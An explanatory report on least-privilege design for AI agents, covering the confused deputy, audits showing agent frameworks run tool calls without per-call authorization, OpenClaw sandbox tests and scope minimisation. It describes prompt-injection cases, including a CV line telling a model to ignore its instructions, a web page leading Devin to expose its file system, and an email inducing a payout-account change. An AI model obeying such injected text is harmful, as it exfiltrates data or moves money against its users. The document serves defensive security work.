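# Least-privilege access for AI agents, and why agent frameworks assume a trusted environment

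## Least privilege and what an AI agent is able to do

Least privilege is the computer security rule that a program or person gets only the access its task requires, for only as long as the task requires it. The rule is half a century old and now has to cover AI agents. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines these as AI models that act on computer systems for a user by calling tools repeatedly in a loop. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails and write a summary to a text file. The agent searches the mailbox, retrieves messages and writes to the disk. Each step requires access, and someone has to decide how much to grant.

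Consumers already give AI agents broad access to their accounts. OpenAI's Dots, personal agents inside ChatGPT, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan. Dots can also sign in to websites through a password manager, as Ortiz reports in *Dots opens up* (2026). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes an agent that notices a price drop on a recently bought television and starts a refund request once the user approves. Approval steps like this limit some actions, but for the rest, the connected accounts determine the agent's blast radius, meaning everything it could damage or disclose if an attacker fully hijacked it.

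### One turn of an agent

The language model inside an agent only produces text. Ordinary code around it, called the agent runtime, carries out actions such as opening a file or sending a message. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop between model and runtime in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Programmers often build agents with an agent framework, a software library for programs in which a model chooses which tools to call.

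The runtime first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools and their arguments, a few facts about the machine, and the user's request. It sends this prompt to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. In Bolin's example, the user wants an architecture diagram in a project's README file, and the model returns a call to a tool named `shell` with the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The runtime runs the command, appends the output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a message, and one turn may include hundreds of calls.

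The command runs with the permissions of the runtime's account. Printing a README is harmless, but the same `shell` tool could delete a directory or print a file of passwords if the account had permission and no sandbox (an enforced boundary around the process) blocked it. The text of the README, which a stranger may have written, also becomes part of the prompt. The runtime sends that text to the model with every later query until it condenses the conversation to save space.

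### Three principles from 1975

The classic statement of least privilege is in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which lists eight design principles for protection mechanisms. Security courses still teach from the page that lists these principles, and Levchenko's lecture *Principles* (2017) reproduces that page in full. Three of the eight principles matter most for agents.

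Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege is that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges needed to complete the job. Their main reason, which does not involve attackers, is that this limits the damage from an accident or error. They add that it reduces interactions among privileged programs, which makes unintended uses of privilege less likely, and that it leaves fewer programs to audit after a misuse.

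Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses access unless a rule permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the idea to E. Glaser in 1965 and argue that it makes mistakes easier to notice. If an administrator leaves an entry off an allowlist (a list of permitted items, with everything else refused), something stops working and a user complains. If the administrator leaves an entry off a list of forbidden items, the system grants access it should have refused, and nobody may ever notice in normal use.

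Complete mediation requires the system to check authority on every access to every object. The system must therefore reliably identify the source of each request, and designers should distrust reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. Both requirements are awkward for agents. When a user approves a tool once at the start of a session, later calls rely on that stored approval. The source of a request can also be unclear, because the runtime issues the call to `shell`, but either the user's sentence or a line in the README may have prompted it.

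Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary distinguishes authentication, which is verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, from authorization, which is granting access to certain information. An agent may pass the identity check and still attempt something it should not be allowed to do. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), point out that a typical access token carries a permission such as "send email" without specifying the task or the recipient. The mail server can confirm that a message comes from a particular person's assistant, but the token doesn't show whether that person wanted this message sent to this address. Surapani and colleagues treat the model's output, including its choice of tool, as one input to the authorization decision, which another component has to make.

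### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 article by Norm Hardy, gives the standard example of authentication without proper authorization. Hardy calls it "a nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory named SYSX. Users ran it on their own programs and could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to STAT, a file in the same directory. To allow this, the engineers gave the compiler a "home files license", the right to write any file in SYSX. The company's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file named BILL. A user learned that name and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because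 the compiler held the license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Every check worked as designed, but Hardy argues that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who started it and the license, and had no way to specify which to use for a given file. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own legitimate access on behalf of a party who lacks that access. University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *Confused Deputy*, attribute the fault to too much ambient authority, which is access a program can use simply because of the account or process it runs in, without naming a specific grant. The license applied whenever the compiler opened a file, including in cases nobody had in mind when they granted it.

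Hardy considers the obvious patches and finds them all inadequate. The compiler could reject file names in SYSX, but some users had good reason to write there. It could reject BILL by name, but other files in the directory were sensitive too, and somebody would have to revise the compiler whenever another was added. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. The rule for opening a file eventually required fourteen boolean operators.

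His answer is the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a resource and authorizes its use. The compiler would hold one capability for STAT, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user without a capability for BILL could not give the compiler one. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) trace the difference to how systems refer to resources. When a system keeps a list of permitted users beside each file, the file's name is separate from the right to use it, so a program can take a name from one party and apply rights that came from another. In a tool call, too, the arguments are names (a path, an email address, an account number), the rights come from the runtime, and nothing in the call itself ties the two together.

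### Prompt injection

An attacker can exploit an agent with ordinary prose, whereas exploiting a compiler requires finding the right file name. Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, is text that an attacker places where a model will read it, to make the model act on the attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter whose system asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may well comply.

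Database programmers faced a similar-looking problem in SQL injection, where text typed into a web form runs as a database command. They addressed it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text separately so that the database engine can never interpret the text as a command. Current language models have no equivalent. They receive instructions and data in one stream and predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all of it. Codex does assign a role to each item in its prompt, ranking system messages above developer messages and developer messages above user messages, but by Bolin's account a role indicates how much weight the content should have, which does not prevent the model from treating data as instructions.

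Developers can train models to favour higher-ranking instructions, mark untrusted passages as data, or scan for known attacks. David C accepts that such measures make attacks harder but warns against filtering for particular phrases, because an attacker can reword endlessly. Surapani and colleagues likewise say that training reduces unauthorized proposals but does not guarantee that none occur.

Christodorescu and colleagues point out that users often want an agent to act on instructions it comes across, a difficulty that better separation would not remove. A tool's documentation, for example, is outside text that is supposed to change the agent's behaviour. Similarly, an agent summarising one issue on the code-hosting site GitLab may find that it depends on a second issue and sensibly summarise both. This differs from an attack in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes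 the task, but a model that receives only a sequence of text has poor evidence of where an instruction came from.

So the agent is a confused deputy, and a worse one than Hardy's compiler, because engineers could redesign the compiler. David C calls language models "inherently confusable". His argument rests on how current models process text, so it doesn't rule out a design that avoids the problem, but anyone deploying an agent today has to plan for injections that succeed. He estimates the resulting harm as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He also cites a rule of thumb from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent reading email from strangers would then have only the tools one would give to a stranger.

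Surapani and colleagues describe what happens without such a rule. A user authorizes an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but does not pass on the restriction to reading. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. As at Tymshare, the last system in the chain correctly identifies its caller but cannot determine whom the caller is acting for.

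### Users, mistakes and attackers

Careless or malicious users can do harm through an agent, as outside attackers can. If a company's assistant runs under an account that can open every personnel file, any employee who can talk to the assistant may be able to learn a colleague's salary by asking. Here least privilege means giving the agent no more access than the person using it has.

The model can also make a mistake without anyone intending harm. This is more likely over a long run of tool calls than in a single call. Suppose, for illustration, that one call in a thousand is a damaging mistake and that the mistakes are independent. Over a turn of 300 calls, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. If the agent can write only to a scratch directory, most of those mistakes do very little harm.

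There are real cases of attacks by outsiders. Christodorescu and colleagues describe one on Devin, a coding agent whose `expose_port` tool made a program on its machine reachable from the internet for testing. A malicious web page contained instructions for Devin to start a web server over its entire file system, publish it with that tool and send the address to the attacker. Restricting the tool to a few ports, through a setting the agent could not change, would have reduced the exposure.

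Limits on access help in all three situations because they work the same way whatever caused the bad call. They do not help when the task itself requires the access that the harmful action uses. For example, an agent that must send email can send the wrong email. Christodorescu and colleagues describe eleven attacks on real products. By their descriptions, six violate least privilege and all eleven violate secure information flow, the rule that sensitive data must not pass to places without clearance for it. The count of six is arguably too low, because it leaves out an attack on OpenAI's browsing agent Operator. The agent was asked to investigate an issue on the code-hosting site GitHub and ended up copying personal details from another website where the user was logged in, a login the task hardly required. But a task may well require both reading private data and sending messages, and an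 attacker can then combine the two permitted actions to leak the data.

### Two meanings of "trusted environment"

Hardware makers use a phrase close to "trusted environment" for something else. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023) defines confidential computing as the protection of data in use by computing in a "hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". This is an enclave, a sealed region of a machine, and Microsoft's *What is confidential computing?* explains that code outside it can neither read nor tamper with the data inside. An enclave can therefore protect an agent from a host that tries to read its data, but not from a malicious email that the agent itself loads into its prompt. The runtime inside the enclave would carry out the resulting tool call even though its own code was intact.

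In agent frameworks, a trusted environment is the assumption that the model's output, the tools, the inputs and the host machine are all safe, so the runtime can execute what the model proposes with few checks of its own. The term does not refer to hardware here.

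## What agent frameworks check before a tool runs, and why they check so little

Suppose a shop has an agent that answers its email. One of the agent's tools, `update_payout_account`, changes the bank account that receives the shop's income. An email arrives, supposedly from the finance department, with new bank details. The model treats the email as genuine and returns a call to `update_payout_account` with the argument `account=acct_ATTACKER_999`. The framework then handles the call with ordinary code, which in the best-known frameworks is short enough to follow step by step.

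### From the model's output to running code

LangGraph, the runtime underneath the LangChain library, runs tools through a component called `ToolNode`. According to the reference page LangChain's *ToolNode*, developers can give it ready-made tool objects or plain Python functions. LangGraph turns a plain function into a tool by inferring a schema, which describes the function's arguments and their types. When a call arrives, `ToolNode` looks up the tool by name and checks the arguments against the schema. If they don't fit, it sends the model a description of the error, and the model can try again. If they fit, it runs the function. The call with `acct_ATTACKER_999` passes this check because the schema only requires text, so the function changes the payout account.

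LlamaIndex, another open-source framework, works in much the same way. It first checks that a tool with the requested name exists. LlamaIndex's *Agent Classes* reproduces in full the function that then runs the tool. Its main line, `await tool.acall(**tool_input)`, calls the tool with whatever arguments the model wrote, and no part of the function checks a policy. Most of the remaining code turns errors into text for the model to read. The function passes on unchanged only the kind of error a tool raises when it has to wait for an outside event, such as a person's answer.

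Both frameworks therefore decide in advance which tools to offer an agent (capability gating), but by default neither decides whether each call may run with its actual arguments (per-call authorization). Nothing between the model and the shop's bank details checks whether money may go to this account in this conversation.

A careful developer can narrow the gap with the schema. If the schema gives `acct_MERCHANT_001` as the only permitted value for `account`, the shape check rejects every other account. This is enough for a shop with one account, but developers usually set the schema before the agent starts work, so it can't handle rules that depend on who is asking or how much money has already gone out that day.

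### Two audits of the defaults

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited fixed versions of the public source code of three projects in June 2026: LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, a library that offers the payment company's operations as tools. Mellafe Zuvic looked for a deterministic check that runs before a tool takes effect, examines the concrete argument values, and refuses any call it cannot approve. All three gate capabilities, but none has such a check by default.

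LangChain runs functions called callbacks when a tool runs, but these are for observation and can't reliably block the tool. If the model calls a tool that does not exist, LlamaIndex returns a "not found" result to the model and raises no security alert. Stripe's toolkit has a fixed list of permitted actions and a restricted key that limits what it can do at Stripe. Within those limits, it forwards the model's values for the amount, the customer and the payment, so an agent that is allowed to issue refunds can choose their size. Mellafe Zuvic did not examine the server that Stripe runs remotely, which may have further checks.

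The payout call at the start of this section comes from a test by Mellafe Zuvic that connected real LangChain tools to a mock merchant system, with a fixed malicious output in place of a live model. LangChain ran the call, which changed the mock account. A companion test reproduced the gap in LlamaIndex. With ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's own authorization layer, in front of the tool, the same call did not run.

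A fixed output shows what the framework does once the model has gone wrong, but not how often models go wrong. For that, Mellafe Zuvic uses a separate benchmark of 27 models, which measures how often a model attempts an unauthorized call after reading an injected instruction that poses as part of the task. The average was 60% for twelve cheaper models suited to high-volume work and 19% for fifteen flagship models. Individual models ranged from 0% for `gemini-3.1-pro-preview` to 100% for `gpt-4o-mini`. The exact rates will not carry over to other settings, because one author wrote all the test cases and the report on them describes only single-turn scenarios. The spread still matters because, with no check in the runtime, a company that switches to a cheaper model may also weaken its main protection.

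The second audit, *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026), came out at the end of August and checked four systems against eight requirements, most of which concern credentials. Authority should trace back to a human grant and should only narrow when one agent passes it to another. Credentials should work only for the program that received them, expire quickly, rotate automatically and stop working soon after someone revokes them. A tamper-evident log should record the chain of authority behind each privileged action. The last requirement, which Dantuluri and Sundi call the crux, is that something other than the model makes the authorization decision.

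The researchers ran LangGraph with a script in place of the model and found that calls outside the agent's task went through. They inspected the code that executes tools in CrewAI and AutoGen, two frameworks for building teams of cooperating agents. They also read the specification for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to external tools and data. The three frameworks met none of the eight requirements by default. MCP at least partly met some of them, because its authorization rules build on an existing standard for access tokens. The paper rates MCP twice, and the two ratings differ on key rotation, revocation and logging.

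| Project | Version | Method | Authorization of calls by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | commits 00ad96c and bdb323e | Mellafe Zuvic: source reading, LangChain test | none on argument values |
| LlamaIndex | 0.14.23 | Mellafe Zuvic: source reading, companion test | none on argument values |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | commits 0b4961f and f54c9e6 | Mellafe Zuvic: source reading | none on argument values in the public code |
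| LangGraph | 1.2.10 | Dantuluri and Sundi: execution | none |
| CrewAI | 1.15.13 | Dantuluri and Sundi: code inspection | none |
| AutoGen | 0.7.5 | Dantuluri and Sundi: code inspection | none |
| MCP authorization rules | revision of 28 July 2026 | Dantuluri and Sundi: specification reading | partial |

Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells LLM Shield, a commercial alternative to controls such as ScopeGate. The company gains if readers decide the frameworks are inadequate, and the choice of requirements makes the score look worse than it is. For example, hardly anyone expects a Python library to rotate keys. Dantuluri and Sundi also write that none of the frameworks "claims to be an authorization system". They built a "default runtime" that fails all four of their attacks, but its failure is weak evidence because they designed it without any of the eight protections. Their LangGraph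 result is better evidence because it comes from running the framework and agrees with what Mellafe Zuvic found by reading the source of an overlapping code base.

### How far "most frameworks" holds

The two audits cover six code bases and one specification. LangChain and LangGraph come from the same company and share code, and the Stripe toolkit is a set of payment tools for other frameworks. That leaves four well-known families of general-purpose frameworks, and only LangGraph appears in both audits. Neither audit sampled from a list of frameworks or weighted its results by use, and neither covered OpenAI's Agents SDK. Lazer, Gupta and colleagues (2026) add some support in *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks*, where they report that LangChain leaves authorization to the application or its middleware and that LangChain has no mandatory sandbox.

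Aravind (2026) makes the broader claim in *AgentWall*, writing that most frameworks focus on capability and workflow rather than on enforcing policy at runtime. The paper introduces Aravind's own control and doesn't count how many frameworks fit the claim. Of its three examples, only AutoGen is a framework in the usual sense, since ReAct is a way of prompting a model and Toolformer is a way of training one.

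The evidence supports saying that several of the most popular frameworks, in versions current in mid-2026, did not authorize argument values by default. The same is plausibly true of most frameworks, but nobody has counted. Nobody knows what share of companies add their own check before going live.

### Why the check is missing

Part of the explanation follows directly from how the frameworks work, and part is inference from what their makers publish.

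An agent framework is a library and has no permissions of its own. A program that imports LangGraph still runs as one process under one account, and the library can do whatever that account can do. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the developer supplies the surrounding application and decides what privileges the finished program holds. The framework's maintainers never see the account and cannot reduce its privileges from inside the library.

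Tools usually run as functions in the same process as the agent, so they share its memory and secrets. In an example from LlamaIndex's documentation, a developer attaches a user's access token to a function that searches a knowledge base, and the model writes only the search question. This protects the token by keeping it out of the model's prompt, but every question the model writes is still sent with that token. A tool that runs arbitrary code is riskier, since it can typically read any key in the process's environment.

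A framework could start a separate, restricted process for each tool, but operating systems restrict processes in different ways. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) reports that the sandbox in Nanobot, a small open-source agent, works only on Linux, so Nanobot's developers leave it off by default to stay compatible with Windows and macOS.

Frameworks may also check so little because their designers treat a tool call like an ordinary function call, though this is an inference from the form of the existing checks. LlamaIndex's *Tools* compares defining tools to defining any other programming interface, except that an agent will use it in place of a human. In an ordinary program, the same team usually writes both the function and the code that calls it. A type check catches the team's mistakes, and nobody asks whether the caller is entitled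 to the values it passes. Sending the error back so that the model can try again also treats a bad call as an honest mistake. That assumption is no longer safe once a stranger's email can determine the arguments.

LangChain's own advice still tends to reflect this older view. Its *Security policy* gives three example scenarios, in which an agent deletes files it should not, writes malicious data to an outside service, or drops a database table. In all three, a user asks for the harmful action, rather than the agent picking it up from a document it read. The recommended limits, such as read-only credentials and a restricted directory, would help in either case, but a developer who trusts their users could read the policy and conclude that the risk is small.

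Commercial incentives probably matter as well, though no source measures them. Developers choose a framework for what it lets an agent do and how quickly they can get something working, so a tool call refused in the first five minutes looks to them like a defect.

The best reason frameworks check so little is that the developers of a general library cannot know each deployer's policy. Only the shop knows that `acct_MERCHANT_001` is its account, so no framework could ship a list that includes it. Mellafe Zuvic insists that the operator must supply this information and that a model must never supply it, at any stage, because an injection that corrupts the call could otherwise corrupt the rule too.

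A framework could still ship an empty policy and, following Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, refuse to run a tool until the developer wrote a rule for it. Most tools are harmless, but a framework cannot determine from a plain function whether it reads the weather or moves money, so it would have to require developers to label their tools. That is a nuisance but hardly impossible. The lack of a universal policy therefore explains why frameworks leave the rules blank, but not why they allow a tool to run when it has no rule.

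### The maintainers' case

The maintainers do not believe that a model's output is safe. LangChain tells developers to assume that a model may use any credential in every way the credential's permissions allow. It says that Deep Agents, its ready-made agent with file tools and sub-agents, follows a "trust the LLM" approach, in which the agent can do anything its tools allow. It then tells developers to set boundaries in the tools or a sandbox rather than rely on the model to police itself. The default code therefore assumes a trusted environment, while the documentation warns against relying on that assumption.

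A good argument for this position is that a check inside the agent's process can fail along with the process, whereas a container or a database permission is enforced from outside. Deployers also know things the library's developers do not, such as which files are sensitive. Langflow, a tool for assembling agent workflows, also leaves security to the deployer. Its documentation tells anyone who offers it as a service to assume that any code it executes could be malicious, and to enforce authentication, authorization and customer separation outside the Langflow container.

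LangChain drew a similar line in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. A June 2024 version of the rules distinguished vulnerabilities from "developer responsibility" and listed tools as out of scope. LangChain accepts the deployer's responsibility for its hosted product, which it deploys itself. The company's disclosure programme for that product, on the security reporting platform Intigriti, counts escaping the sandbox, or abusing an agent to reach systems beyond its intended boundaries, as a vulnerability.

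The introductory example for Deep Agents creates a working agent from a model name and a one-sentence system prompt, and requires no policy. The developer can choose where the agent stores files and runs commands. One option keeps files in the agent's temporary state. Another runs shell commands directly on the host machine, and LangChain describes it as unrestricted. A developer who picks the second option for convenience gets a working agent, with no error to show that the sandbox is missing.

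Isolation also doesn't control which account the payout call uses. A container that lets the agent reach the payment service lets it send either account number, since both requests go to the same address with the same valid key. Isolating the agent is sound advice for files and networks, but for calls like this one deployers also need a rule about which values are allowed. In the default path, that rule can only go inside the tool function, where each developer has to remember to write it.

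### Agents that arrive complete

The division of labour between library and deployer breaks down when there is no developer between the software and its user. People install OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent first released in November 2025, on their own computers. Zhang and colleagues contrast LangChain and LlamaIndex with agents like OpenClaw, which come with the planning loop, the tools and the connections to the machine already in place, and which run with the full privileges of whoever launches them. Every component has the same privileges, so a fault in the part that loads third-party extensions (called skills) can expose the user's stored passwords as easily as a fault in the shell tool.

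Between 31 January and 15 May 2026, OpenClaw published 602 security advisories in its repository. Zhang and colleagues could recover the vulnerable source code for 446 of them, of which 146 were high or critical in severity. The largest class, with 77 advisories, was authorization bypass, where a permission check existed but a caller could get around it, so adding missing checks is only part of the work. The total is weak evidence about whether OpenClaw is less secure than its rivals, because a popular project attracts many people looking for bugs.

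Finding these faults automatically is hard too. Standard scanning rules flagged 14% to 22% of the 217 advisories that Zhang and colleagues held back for testing, depending on the scanner. Their rules for agent code raised this to between 67% and 75%, counting any alert in a file that the fix changed. On OpenClaw's current code, though, only 6 of 50 sampled alerts from the new rules were real problems.

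Pirch and colleagues compare this kind of agent to an operating system. The model is like an untrusted user, tools are like the system calls that user makes, and the runtime is like the kernel, which should enforce the rules whatever the user does. An operating system's kernel has privileges that user programs lack, but in many OpenClaw-style agents, tool execution, memory and file access all have the same level of trust, and some rules exist only as text in the prompt.

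They tested four agents with sixteen attacks, using the recommended settings where possible. Each attack came from either a malicious skill or another person allowed to message the agent. They watched for the effect from inside the operating system's kernel, so they did not have to rely on the agent's account of its actions. An attack counted as successful if it worked once in three tries.

| Agent | Sandbox during the test | Successful attacks, of 16 | Successful attacks on the host's files, settings and secrets, of 5 |
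|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | off, the default | 16 | 5 |
| NemoClaw (OpenClaw inside a container) | on, around the whole agent | 11 | 1 |
| IronClaw | on, for directly called tools | 7 (4 not applicable) | 1 |
| Nanobot | on, switched on for the test | 7 (1 not applicable) | 0 |

The last column is good evidence for sandboxing, but the column before it shows its limits. All four agents let one user extract another user's data, and attackers could make all four message outsiders, because these attacks use functions the agents have for legitimate reasons. The agents also differ in much besides their sandboxes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sandboxing. IronClaw, for example, did well partly because it has fewer features to attack.

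Without a sandbox, the remaining defence is the model's judgement. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) ran 47 hostile scenarios against OpenClaw with six models. OpenClaw resisted between 17% and 83% of them, depending on the model.

Pirch and colleagues conclude that such a system should be secure by default, because ordinary users can't be expected to have the knowledge that stricter settings require. This is hard to dispute for installed agents. The argument that isolation is the deployer's job depends on the deployer having a security team, and LangChain's policy advises developers to consult theirs. But someone who installs OpenClaw to manage a calendar is also a deployer, and has no security team to consult.

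### What had changed by late 2026

According to Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta blast radius reduction in AI agent deployments*, most agent harnesses (the software around the model) now include some kind of sandboxing, but users often have to switch it on. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses the operating system's kernel to restrict file and network access after the user enters `/sandbox`. OpenClaw can run each session's tool calls in a separate container if the user enables it, though its documentation describes this as "not a perfect security boundary". In LangChain's Deep Agents, a sandbox is one of the backends a developer can configure.

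*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls that apply while a model is running, compares four large vendors and lists only OpenAI as providing its own sandbox, through Sandbox Agents. The other three vendors' documentation leaves customers to build the sandbox. Anthropic, for instance, publishes an example container for its computer-use tool, but it supplies only a description of the arguments for its shell tool.

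That comparison gives little weight to managed runtimes, which are services that host the agent for the customer. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes several, including Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore and Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents, which entered public beta in April 2026. According to the paper, AgentCore customers still assemble its security from separate Amazon services, and Anthropic's protections, such as lists of permitted interfaces, are off by default. Benkovich and Valkov sell a rival platform, and their comparison uses the same symbol for "partial" and "unknown", so it is more useful for finding out what exists than for judging which product is safest.

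Some software now also checks argument values. Deep Agents has optional access rules for files. With its ordinary file backend, these rules apply both to the path the model requested and to the file a link at that path points to. In Anthropic's agent software, actions on certain critical paths need approval even if the user has written a rule that allows them. Its documentation describes this as "a permission gate, not a sandbox". These are narrow checks on file paths, but they show that general-purpose agent software can ship with rules about values when the dangerous values are the same for everyone.

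LangGraph provides a hook for checking a call's values against the shop's own rules. A developer can pass `ToolNode` a `wrap_tool_call` function, which receives each call before the tool runs and can be written to refuse it. The default is `None`, so the payout call goes through until somebody at the shop writes the function and lists the accounts it should accept. LangChain also has middleware that pauses a call until a person approves it.

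## Working out the least access a task needs

Any check on an agent's tool calls, including one a developer writes into LangGraph's hook, needs a list of what to allow. To draw up that list, somebody first has to find out what the agent can reach now.

### Taking the inventory

The inventory covers every tool, credential, file path, network destination, memory store and sub-agent (a second agent to which the first hands part of its work). It includes memory because an agent may save a note during one task and read it during another, so an injected instruction can persist after the session in which it arrived. For each entry, the developer notes whether the agent can use it to read, write or send data out. Some entries do more than their names suggest. For example, a tool that fetches web pages can also send data out in the addresses it requests. The developer then removes whatever the task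 does not use and narrows the rest.

Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels at which to narrow an agent's access: which tools it can see, whether the current step needs a tool at all, which arguments it may pass, how much data the tool returns, and what a sub-agent receives.

In an invented example, a shop with 40,000 customers has a support agent with three tools for customer records, `read_order`, `change_address` and `issue_refund`, and a general `web_fetch` tool. The agent's standing key lets each record tool act on every customer's record. Counting one record per customer, that is 3 × 40,000 = 120,000 tool-record pairs. When a customer opens a ticket about an $80 order that never arrived, the agent needs only two of those pairs, to read that order and to refund it up to $80.

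| Entry | What it does | Reach with the standing key | Reach this ticket needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_order` | reads | 40,000 records | this order |
| `change_address` | writes | 40,000 records | none |
| `issue_refund` | writes, moves money | 40,000 records, any amount | this order, up to $80 |
| `web_fetch` | reads and sends | any web address (no key needed) | none |

With all five levels in place, the agent has two tools instead of four. It can use `issue_refund` only after it has read the order and found that a refund is due. The refund tool accepts only this order number and at most $80, a limit that code outside the model has to enforce. `read_order` returns the item, the price and the delivery status, but no card details. If a sub-agent drafts the reply, it receives those facts and no tools.

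The order number should come from the customer's login or a form rather than from the ticket's text, which may be an attack. Surapani and colleagues warn that the access a task needs can be ambiguous, and that an attacker can manipulate the estimate to make it too broad. A ticket that adds "the same thing happened to my mother's order" may be honest or an attempt to reach a second account, and it is impossible to tell which from the wording.

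### When the smallest permission is not obvious

The shop can limit access this precisely because it controls its own tools. A developer who connects an agent to Gmail or Dropbox has to choose from the permissions those services offer. Under OAuth, a widely used standard for letting one application act on an account in another, these permissions are called scopes, and each covers a group of operations.

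Developers often choose scopes that are too broad. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng et al., 2025) compared the scopes that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested with the smallest set that would support their advertised tools. Six of the nine connectors listed in the paper requested broader scopes than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector advertised read-only features that needed scopes allowing 32 operations, but the scopes it requested allowed 50, including changing and deleting email.

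Sometimes no single choice gives the least access. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. To read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, a developer can grant `bigquery`, which allows 286 operations across 10 services, including some writes. The alternative is `cloud-platform.read-only`, which is Google's read-only credential but allows 565 operations across 27 services. A company that mainly fears damage should prefer the read-only scope, while one that mainly fears leaks may prefer `bigquery`. A tool that compares scopes by number of operations, as MiniScope does by default, would favour `bigquery` even though it allows writes.

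Xu found such ties in 30% to 33% of tasks for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's business services, and in 3.2% of tasks built around Google's resources. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so the percentages don't show how often agents encounter ties in practice. They still suggest that whoever approves a grant should see the alternatives.

### Why combinations matter more than single permissions

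Together, the support agent's permissions could let a stranger steal customer data, even though each looks reasonable by itself. The agent has to read tickets and orders, and fetching web pages is a small convenience. A stranger could write a ticket telling the agent to look up other customers, put their details into a web address on the stranger's server, and fetch it.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named this combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. He advises people who assemble their own tools never to combine all three, because nobody knows how to prevent prompt injection reliably. He is scornful of products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security. One of his examples of the trifecta is GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public issues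 that anyone can file, read private repositories, and create pull requests that exposed what it had read.

Removing `web_fetch` does not fully break the trifecta for the support agent, because its reply to the customer is also external communication. With the standing key, an attacker could open a ticket and receive another customer's address in the reply. If the agent can read only the order of the person who opened the ticket, its reply can't leak another customer's data.

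The trifecta concerns stolen data, so it doesn't cover an injection that triggers a wrongful refund. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is broader. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it allows an agent at most two of three properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

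An agent that needs all three must not act autonomously and needs a person's approval or some other reliable validation. Meta also lets an agent switch which two properties it has during a session, provided the change breaks the attacker's path. For example, an agent could browse the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

Even with narrower access, the support agent still has all three properties, because it reads a stranger's text, sees a customer's order and moves money. Under Meta's rule, a person or some other reliable check has to approve the $80 refund. Arguably, it would be enough to have a fixed check that the courier lost the parcel and that nobody has already refunded the order.

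This result points to a weakness in the rule. It treats each property as present or absent, so it identifies dangerous designs but doesn't reflect changes that make them less dangerous. An agent that can refund one order and an agent that can refund 40,000 customers both have B and C, although the first could lose the shop at most $80 and the second could put it out of business.

Another objection is that Meta's diagram, which Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reposted, goes too far in labeling every overlap of two properties "Safe". An agent that reads strangers' messages and posts on a public page may hold no private data, but an attacker could still make it publish libel in the company's name. Meta is more careful in its text, where it limits the rule to the most severe results of prompt injection, excludes ordinary agent mistakes and excessive privileges, and describes the rule as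 a supplement to least privilege.

The vendor Evoke Security (2025) complains on its blog that the rule either limits what an agent can do or shifts the burden to a user who will fail at it. Meta concedes much of this, noting that users may blindly confirm a warning and that the rule fits some background agents badly because a person's approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

### Permissions spread over several agents

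Dividing work among agents can hide a dangerous combination. Suppose the shop adds a second agent that approves refunds above $80 after reading the support agent's case notes. The support agent can't approve large refunds, and the approver never sees a ticket, so each agent's inventory looks fine on its own. But a ticket containing injected instructions can make the support agent write a misleading note, and the approver may grant a refund because of it.

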